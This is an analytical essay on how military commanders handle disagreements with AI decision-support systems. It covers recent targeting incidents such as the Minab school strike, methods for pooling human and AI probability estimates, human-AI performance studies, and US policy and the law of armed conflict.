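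Readers of an analyst's report on a ship's cargo believed it and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were in the air. According to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report only just before the planned operation. They called off the operation after finding that the analyst had produced the report with AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

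Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than it fits the report's readers, who apparently didn't know that AI had been involved. They trusted a familiar format and a colleague's work. The second use of AI made this worse by removing visible signs of where the claim came from. A commander reading such a report has no reason to apply whatever skepticism they have about chatbots.

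Tracing the claim about the cargo back to the manifest or the intercepts could have exposed the error much earlier. If the report had labeled the conclusions that came from a chatbot, readers would have known which ones to check. Schuler says military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

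There is less public evidence for this incident than for the Vincennes or the Tornado. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the military has released no findings. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgment. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting with China, but a war would have required several further decisions.

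### Maven in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 with an air campaign that relied heavily on Maven, a platform made by the company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven works, based on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders can then choose a target and a means of striking it on the same screen.

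Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Users could then ask for lists of particular kinds of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The U.S. government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

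American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by the U.S. military in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because staffs can prepare and review the first day's targets well in advance. Later in the campaign, when new target lists followed within minutes of damage reports, the pace may be a better guide to how much time was available for review.

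Striking many targets did not settle the war. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list, but fighting continued into November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The mistake resembles the reliance on body counts in Vietnam.

### The Minab school strike, 28 February 2026

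One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the military's internal review. These sources said military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack.

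A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit a school. Central Command's staff believed they were striking a naval base. According to Bloomberg's sources, some of them placed too much confidence in recommendations from Maven, an AI system.

The site was once part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base, but it had changed long before the strike. An analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

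Several checks could have exposed the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

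American targeting rules also include target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command used this step. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

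### Did Maven contribute?

According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon says Maven does not select targets by itself. Nobody has publicly established what part, if any, Claude played. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know, The Next Web reported that month.

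These statements are compatible with what Bloomberg's sources said. The database could have been wrong, Maven could have passed the error on as a recommendation, and a person could have approved it. In that case, the software would have contributed to the mistake even though it worked as designed.

It is harder to say whether a slower process without Maven would have spared the school. People had already reviewed the building several times and left the record unchanged, which suggests the error could have survived without AI. But Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and a staff that spent hours on a shorter list might have looked at newer images. Evidence that some staff trusted Maven too much supports this possibility, but it comes from anonymous sources who described a general attitude. It does not show that anyone had doubts about this target and set them aside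 because of Maven.

### Casualties, changes and the inquiry

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Among early American reports, Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died in all. Some reports may have confused the number of children with the total, since 168 appears as both.

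In September, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to the summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian activity, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

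These changes address the right weakness, since a comparison with public images might have flagged the play area. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst dismisses a warning or never sees it, the wrong entry will remain for the next user. No published test shows how many outdated targets the new version catches, or how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

The military had not published its inquiry as of 26 November 2026. Preliminary findings that the United States was responsible had reached the press by 11 March, and investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on the pressure from Congress in July. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold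 Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited an October Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### When did anyone disagree?

| Incident | Was the machine's indication right? | Did people act on it? | Did anyone disagree before the action? |
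|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Yes | No, they misread it | Yes, one officer suggested a commercial flight |
| Patriot | No | Yes | Not as far as the inquiries show |
| Petrov | No | No | Yes, Petrov himself |
| Chinese ship | No | Yes, until the late check | Only once officials examined the report |
| Minab | No, on Bloomberg's account | Yes | Only in a note that commanders never saw |

No simple rule about trusting people or machines would have worked in all five cases. Believing the machine would have saved Flight 655, but it would also have led Petrov to report an attack. A crew that distrusted the machine would have spared the Tornado but left troops exposed to real ballistic missiles.

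On the Vincennes, the captain heard a different interpretation and rejected it. But the crew thought they were describing the aircraft on their screens, so they did not knowingly overrule Aegis. A commander may therefore contradict a system without realizing it, and then nobody will start a procedure for settling the disagreement.

In the Patriot, ship and Minab cases, people adopted the machine's assessment before forming their own. Petrov was in a better position because he had independent reasons for doubt, including his view of how an American attack would begin. The crew in Kuwait had little to go on besides their own system's classification. At Minab, Maven's recommendation and the staff's belief both agreed with the database, but they apparently depended on it, so their agreement added no evidence.

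An independent check can catch errors that repeated checks against the same source miss. Suppose 2 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong. Reviewers could compare 1,000 targets from it with the same database ten times and still approve all 20 wrong ones. A single check against new images that catches 80 percent of the errors would leave four.

People could have stopped the action in all five cases, and they did so in two. Keating uses the near-boarding of the Chinese ship to argue that a "human in the loop" does not remove the dangers of military AI. The Vincennes and Patriot cases support this, since errors got past human operators in both, even without machine learning. Human review can still help. Petrov and the officials who examined the ship's cargo may have prevented disasters, and in both cases they had a reason to question the information and some way to check it.

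### Why known incidents are a biased sample

The five cases can show how errors happen but not how often. Incidents become public when many people die, an ally demands an explanation, or someone talks to a reporter. The table omits the most common outcome, a commander following a correct recommendation, because it isn't newsworthy.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A system advises on 1,000 targets and is right about 950 of them. Its users reject 10 percent of its correct recommendations and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so they make 95 errors by rejecting good advice and 30 by accepting bad advice. Accepting bad advice often means striking the wrong place, so suppose a third of those errors become public. Rejecting good advice usually means a real target escapes, so suppose only one in 50 of those errors becomes public. The press would then report ten cases of over-reliance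 and about two of under-reliance, although under-reliance was about three times as common.

Secrecy adds to the problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had identified as a Houthi anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* could describe the chain of errors in detail because the Navy had released its investigation. The Pentagon has withheld the Minab findings, and the Chinese ship might have remained unknown if CNN's sources had not spoken. The best-documented incidents may therefore not be the most typical or the most serious.

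A fairer assessment would take a random sample of all decisions, including those that seemed to go well, and check what was really at each target. It would also record what the system recommended and what the staff believed beforehand. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its AI tools make things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of the operations they support.

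Studying a whole campaign avoids some of the bias that comes from looking only at famous cases. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the U.S. military introduced AI to its targeting there. This counts against claims that AI had made strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes could also have changed over the same period.

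## How can two conflicting assessments be turned into one decision?

In the river example, the commander's estimate of the probability that the bridge is defended is 0.5, and the decision-support system's estimate is 0.2. The bridge is the better route only if the probability is below 0.4, and the ford is better above that. If the staff can neither scout ahead nor divide the unit, someone has to pick a route. One approach is to merge the two estimates into a single probability, but there are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different routes.

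### Averaging the estimates

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If w is the weight on the commander's estimate, the merged probability is

p = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.2

Equal weights give a combined estimate of 0.35. The bridge is then worth 65 and the ford 60, so the unit takes the bridge. If the commander's estimate gets three-quarters of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.425, the bridge is worth 57.5, and the unit takes the ford. The choice changes when the commander's weight, w, rises above two-thirds, so the staff only has to decide whether the commander deserves more than twice the system's weight.

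Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to

odds = (commander's odds)ʷ × (system's odds)¹⁻ʷ

The commander's odds are 1 to 1 and the system's are 1 to 4. Equal weights give odds of 1 to 2, or 33 percent, and a weight of three-quarters on the commander gives 41 percent. Each weighting leads to the same route as it does with linear pooling.

The two methods differ more when one estimate is extreme. If the system's estimate were 0.01, then with equal weights linear pooling would give 0.26 and logarithmic pooling would give 0.09. If it were exactly 0, logarithmic pooling would give 0 whatever the commander's estimate. So if the system reported 0 percent because no sensor covered the bridge, the pooled estimate would be 0 even if the commander's scouts had seen troops there.

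*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling often outperforms more elaborate methods, which tend to fit noise in past data, but that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the best case for linear pooling is procedural, because it can represent a group's members fairly and because the group's opinion on each question depends only on the members' opinions on that question. Fair representation matters in a committee, but a commander has no obligation to give an AI system a fair say in the decision.

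Logarithmic pooling is easier to justify when both parties have the same information but interpret it differently. Suppose both receive a report that is four times as likely if the bridge is defended as if it is not. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives a 67 percent probability that the bridge is defended, whether they update before or after merging their estimates. Linear pooling gives 65 percent if they update first and 68 percent if they merge first, so someone who controlled when the report reached the staff could influence the result under linear pooling.

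### Combining the evidence

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes logarithmic pooling as averaging the parties' evidence. That makes sense if they have seen the same things. If the commander has heard the scouts and the system has processed the drone video, their evidence should add up instead. Bayes' rule does this when both parties started from the same prior:

combined odds = commander's odds × system's odds ÷ prior odds

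The formula divides by the prior odds because each party's odds already include them, and they would otherwise count twice. It assumes that the two parties' evidence is independent, meaning that someone who knew whether the bridge was defended could not use one party's evidence to predict the other's.

| Shared prior | What the commander's evidence indicates | What the system's evidence indicates | Combined estimate | Route |
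|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing either way | 4 to 1 against defenders | 0.2 | Bridge |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 for defenders | Nothing either way | 0.5 | Ford |

Both rows use the same estimates, 0.5 from the commander and 0.2 from the system. With a prior of 0.5, the commander's evidence favors neither possibility, so the combined estimate should be the system's. With a prior of 0.2, the reverse holds, and the combined estimate should be the commander's. The choice of route changes at a prior of about 0.27. A staff that knows only the two estimates cannot tell which case it is in, so it needs to find out what each party's estimate would have been before the latest reports, and why it changed.

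Combining evidence can even overturn an agreement. Suppose the commander and the AI system both put the probability that the bridge is defended at 0.3. Both estimates favor the bridge, and any average of them is also 0.3. But if only one bridge in ten is normally defended, each estimate must rest on fairly strong evidence of defenders. Together, that evidence raises the probability to 0.62, and the unit should take the ford.

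The commander and the system may also have started from different priors. If the commander began at 50 percent and the system at 20 percent, and neither has learned anything since, there is no evidence to combine. For priors that rest on the same background information, Dietrich and List suggest a logarithmic average. Here that gives 33 percent, which makes the bridge the better choice.

Asking for reasons takes time, and the numbers alone have some value. *Tell Me Why* (2025), which studies how to reward forecasters for explaining their forecasts, treats pooling their numbers as a relatively strong baseline for measuring what the explanations add.

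### Counting the same source twice

The Bayesian formula counts evidence more than once when the assessments share it. Suppose the commander and the system both start with a 20 percent probability that the bridge is defended. A farmer then reports soldiers there, and such a report is twice as likely if the bridge is defended as if it is not. The commander hears this from a scout, and the system finds it in an intelligence summary. Both raise their estimates to 33 percent, and the bridge is still the better route. If the staff treats the two estimates as independent, it gets 50 percent and sends the unit to the ford. Adding a second AI system that had read the same summary would raise the figure to 67 percent, even though all three estimates rely on the same farmer's report.

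The staff can correct the error by replacing the prior odds in the formula with the odds justified by all the information the commander and the AI share. Here that information includes the farmer's report, so the shared odds are 1 to 2 and the combined estimate stays at 33 percent.

Averaging gives the right answer when both parties have the same information, but it gives too little weight to information that only one of them has. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that no set of weights solves this, because any weight on a forecast applies to both the shared and the private information behind it, and the two can't be separated using the number alone. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined estimate rises from 2/3 when the forecasters' information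 overlaps heavily to 4/5 when it overlaps little.

The staff has to find out what each party took from the farmer's report and what it knew independently. Knowing that two sources have a common origin isn't enough. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) shows that a common origin is compatible with any pattern of correlation between them.

Overlap can also come from training. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) points out that experts often have similar training and that models often learn similar features from their training data. Two image-recognition models trained on the same summer photographs may both miss a tank under snow. If both classify the bridge as empty, the second result would therefore add little evidence to the first.

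Adding more opinions does not remove this kind of error. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a correction for when nobody has a track record. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of the others' estimates. The corrected figure is three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction. If a staff's average estimate is that enemy reinforcements are six hours away, but their average prediction is five, the corrected estimate is eight hours. Because people tend to expect others to rely on common knowledge, the gap between the two averages gives some indication of what they know privately. The paper proves that this correction beats a simple average in the settings it considers, but a commander and one system are a very small group, and most systems do not predict what officers will say.

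### Setting the weights

A staff with good records can first check each party's calibration. Suppose the system has rated 100 earlier bridges as 20 percent likely to be defended, and 35 of them were. The staff should then read its "20 percent" as about 35 percent. Averaging that equally with the commander's 50 percent gives 42.5 percent, so the unit should take the ford instead of the bridge.

A hundred cases would still leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The staff could learn very little from ten, because even if the system were perfectly calibrated, four or more of ten such bridges would be defended about 12 percent of the time. Few battalions will attack even ten comparable bridges. An army could collect cases from many units, but the rivers, weather and opponents would differ, and an enemy that learned how the system worked could make the system's past record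 irrelevant.

Weights can also change as events prove one party right. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's result that, under linear pooling, each party's new weight should be proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what then happened. Suppose the commander thought it 60 percent likely that the enemy would shell the near bank at dusk, and the system thought it 20 percent likely. If the shelling happens, weights that were equal become three-quarters for the commander and one-quarter for the system. If their estimates for the bridge are still 0.5 and 0.2, the merged figure rises from 0.35 to 0.425 and the route changes. Elkin and Pettigrew use this result to question whether, with fixed weights, updating before merging should always give the same answer as updating afterward. The example also shows how much a single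 success can shift the weights when the record is short.

Giving each party more weight on the subjects it knows best can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose the commander gives infantry at the bridge a probability of 0.3, tanks 0.2 and nobody 0.5, while the system's figures are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The staff puts three-quarters of the weight on the commander for infantry, three-quarters on the system for tanks, and equal weights on both for nobody. The merged probabilities are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.65, which add up to 1.025. Dietrich and List identify this as a general problem with weights that vary by event. The staff can avoid it by asking the parties different questions, for example using the system's count of vehicles and the commander's judgment of what they are doing there.

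If the staff has no good basis for weighting the two assessments, it can keep the disagreement as a range, here 0.2 to 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew treat this as a form of pooling. It avoids inventing a precise figure that neither party gave, but the staff then needs a decision rule that works with a range.

### Learning to defer

A staff could decide case by case whose answer to use instead of merging the two. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train a system to answer some cases and recognize which ones it should pass to a person. The training data include the correct answers and the answers people gave. Training penalizes the system when it answers wrongly or passes a case to a person who answers wrongly.

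Suppose a system and an analyst have to identify vehicles in 900 clear images and 100 images taken in snow. The system correctly identifies 98 percent of the clear images and 60 percent of the snowy ones, while the analyst correctly identifies 90 percent and 85 percent. The system alone would get 942 images right, and the analyst alone would get 895. If the system learned to give the analyst all the snowy images and no others, together they would get 967 right.

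A system trained to defer can learn to handle some cases itself even when its confidence is low, rather than passing all of them to the analyst. For example, it can learn to keep thermal images that it is unsure about if the analyst is even worse at reading them.

The method needs many cases with known answers and a record of how people did on them. An army could collect these for vehicle images but would struggle to do so for enemy intentions. The system could also fail to recognize that it should pass an unfamiliar case to an analyst, or keep using an old estimate of an analyst's skill after a tired replacement has taken over.

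People who see only the difficult cases also risk "out-of-the-loop" errors, in which someone takes over from a machine without understanding the situation well enough. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) review research on these errors in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. The literature they review also suggests that automating the collection and analysis of information brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. They tested their own criteria on three scientific tasks, such as growing protein crystals, so their scoring method has not been tested directly in military work.

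### Do people and AI do better together?

A commander who considers an AI system's advice might do better than either the commander or the system would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

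The human-AI combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination outscored about 74 percent of unaided people. But the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns by running the same experiment with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest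 that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as military decision-support systems are meant to work. Decisions between fixed options, similar to a commander's choice between the bridge and the ford, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which people created something, similar to a staff drafting a plan, showed a gain of 0.19, though that gain was not statistically significant by itself.

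Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) then built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates their earlier analysis. *AutoAnalysis* reports 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern is not limited to older AI.

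The two analyses differ on what helps. In the first, neither explanations nor a division of labor made a significant difference. In the second, human-AI combinations had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI provided explanations, and did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

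These results are evidence against assuming that a person with the final say will improve on a more accurate system. But neither analysis implies that a commander should leave the decision to whichever party is better, because the researchers identified the better party from the results, while a commander has to guess beforehand. The researchers also measured average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. That applies to air defense, where shooting down one friendly aircraft may outweigh many small gains in speed.

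### A procedure for the staff

These findings suggest a six-step procedure for handling a disagreement. There is evidence for some steps separately, but little for the sequence as a whole. None of the steps changes who has legal authority to give the order.

Before seeing the system's answer, the commander records an estimate, the main reasons for it and the prior. This helps keep the system's answer from influencing the estimate, since the order of opinions can affect a decision. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human-AI Decision-Making* cites experiments in which people decided differently after a computer had categorized something for them. Recording the estimate first also helps avoid double counting. If the commander has already moved toward the system's 0.2, combining the two estimates counts the system's assessment twice. These are good reasons to expect the step to help,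 but they don't prove that headquarters using it make better decisions.

The staff then works out whether the disagreement is about a fact, a probability, a missing option or how much an outcome is worth, because pooling the two assessments helps only when the disagreement is about probabilities. This step rests more on logic than on experiments.

Next, the staff traces the sources behind each estimate and marks those that appear in both. This step has the strongest support from the real incidents. At Minab, an outdated database entry remained in place through repeated reviews, and in the Chinese ship case, officials called off the boarding after learning how the report had been produced. Tracing is slow if a system does not list its sources, so this step depends on what the army required when it bought the software.

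After sorting the sources, the staff compares the value of a further check with the loss from delay. Perfect scouting is worth 21 points at the merged estimate of 0.35, compared with 20 at the commander's estimate and 12 at the system's, because 0.35 is closer to the threshold. A staff that merges the estimates equally should therefore accept a delay that loses 15 points, even though the system alone would not. The calculation is sound, but it relies on guessed inputs.

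The staff should also look for an option that is sound under both assessments. If the unit is large enough, dividing it between the bridge and the ford is the best choice at merged estimates of 0.33, 0.35, 0.425 and 0.5, so the staff can often skip arguing over how to merge the two estimates. The case for this step is also mathematical, and it depends on how honestly the staff has scored the divided plan.

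Finally, the staff logs both estimates, the decision and what turned out to be true. Weighting and learning to defer both require this track record, but it can become biased. If the commander overrules the system and takes the ford, nobody may ever learn whether the bridge was defended, and the log will lack outcomes for cases in which the two disagreed. A drone could fly over the bridge afterward to fill the gap.

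A crew with one minute to identify an incoming aircraft has no time for most of this. It can do some of the work in advance by finding out which warnings are often false and agreeing on what evidence would justify holding fire.

### Reliability or cognitive fit?

In calibration, track records and learning to defer, trust depends on reliability, meaning how often a system is right under known conditions. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, who directs the Strategic Research and Assessment Department at the U.S. Army War College, argues that reliability is not enough to justify trust in systems that draft plans or predict what an enemy will do.

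Pfaff uses a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as enemy intent or future courses of action, has no objectively correct solution. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff also notes that people tend to check a system less when it is reliable.

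Pfaff would therefore assess "cognitive fit", meaning how well the people, software and procedures together suit their environment. Representational fit is whether they detect the relevant information and present it clearly. Inferential fit is whether they produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action. Adaptive fit is whether feedback improves their decisions over time. Commanders and staffs would check all three in every decision cycle and watch for decline.

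At the bridge, a staff might ask whether the map shows the age of each sighting, whether anyone has explained why the enemy left the ford unguarded, and how quickly the estimate changes after the scouts report. In a similar example from Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a model flags armored vehicles in a valley as oddly spread out. The soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden asset such as air defense, and direct the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. They treat the mismatch between the expected and observed patterns as a reason to investigate. The example is invented, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

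The proposal is useful because it covers failures that a test of the software alone would miss. On the Vincennes, for example, measuring representational fit might have revealed, before anyone fired, that the large screens did not show altitude.

But Pfaff draws the line between puzzles and mysteries too sharply. A staff may not know whether the enemy will defend a bridge tonight, but it will find out by morning. It can score many such predictions to learn whether a system is calibrated, as meteorologists do with rain forecasts. Having too few comparable cases makes this harder in practice, but it isn't a reason to stop scoring predictions. Pfaff's argument is stronger for whole plans, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected.

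Inferential fit can also mislead. The Vincennes crew acted on an explanation that was coherent and plausible but wrong. Staffs that judge explanations by plausibility need an outside check, and a record of past accuracy is one of the few available. *Fighting with Data* allows for this by presenting fit as a complement to reliability. An army could test whether fit checks add anything to an accuracy record by running the same exercise with two groups of staffs. Both groups would get the system's accuracy record, but only one would get the fit checks, and the army would compare how often each group acted on planted errors.

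## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result?

A staff can merge two assessments without settling who may overrule whom. In Western armed forces, the commander formally has the final say. The rules leave many questions open, including how much thought an approval requires and who is held responsible for a wrong one.

### American policy in 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. A weapon that picks its own targets needs approval from senior officials unless it qualifies for an exemption. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion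 Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS that predates the 2023 text, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the Pentagon's policy, though many people believe the policy requires one.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed drones. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A program that recommends the ford over the bridge, or ranks targets for a person to approve, does not meet that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and commands the weapons. It would then include a targeting platform once it could order a strike by itself, but still not a system that only advises.

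Two orders in 2026 pushed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In January, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy began requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added that no company should be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval. Together, these orders leave the limits on military AI to law and Pentagon policy rather than to vendors.

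The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell in early September, but there was still no sign of a published replacement in early December. The memorandum holds commanders accountable too, but its accountability clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention strikes on the wrong target.

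Congress may go further. A draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished in June would give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association reports that systems would need a way for people to intervene or take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each target. The military would also log failures and near misses in one place. This record-keeping would be useful because investigators cannot judge an override without knowing what the system showed. However, a congressional watchdog found that some military AI projects do not closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

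Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" as Britain's term, "clear human responsibility" as NATO's, and "meaningful human control", which 42 states supported in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how long a commander should look at a recommendation before approving it.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

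The law of armed conflict applies whatever advice a commander receives. Its main duties for attacks are set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Watching the target by drone for ten minutes may be feasible if it is a parked truck but not if it is a mortar that is firing.

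Courts and lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, commanders are not judged in hindsight, but they can't rely on wishful thinking because they must have used the information sensibly.

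A commander can lawfully act on a mistaken reading of the situation. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have judged the destruction urgently necessary.

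### A commander overrides a warning and is wrong

Suppose an enemy mortar team is using a farmhouse. A decision-support system has detected phone signals and gives a 40 percent chance that 20 civilians are in the cellar. The commander's scouts watched the villagers leave at dusk, so the commander dismisses the warning and orders a strike. The strike kills 20 civilians in the cellar.

The deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful. A lawyer would ask whether the commander could have checked the cellar first. If the mortar was silent and the commander could have used a drone to see through the cellar door within ten minutes, the duty of precaution probably required waiting. If the mortar was killing soldiers every minute, it might not have. The lawyer would also ask why the commander believed the scouts over the system. A general dislike of the software would not be a good reason, but a recent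 sighting by scouts who had watched the whole village would be, especially if the system often mistakes abandoned telephones for people.

Lawyers disagree about how to count an uncertain harm. A 40 percent chance of 20 deaths is 8 deaths on average, but the most likely number is zero. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts split on a similar problem. A minority thought a lower probability of harm should reduce the military advantage needed to justify an attack. The majority rejected this and held that if harm is expected, all of it counts. Under the majority's approach, the commander's choice may depend on whether a 40 percent chance is enough to "expect" anyone in the cellar, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that.

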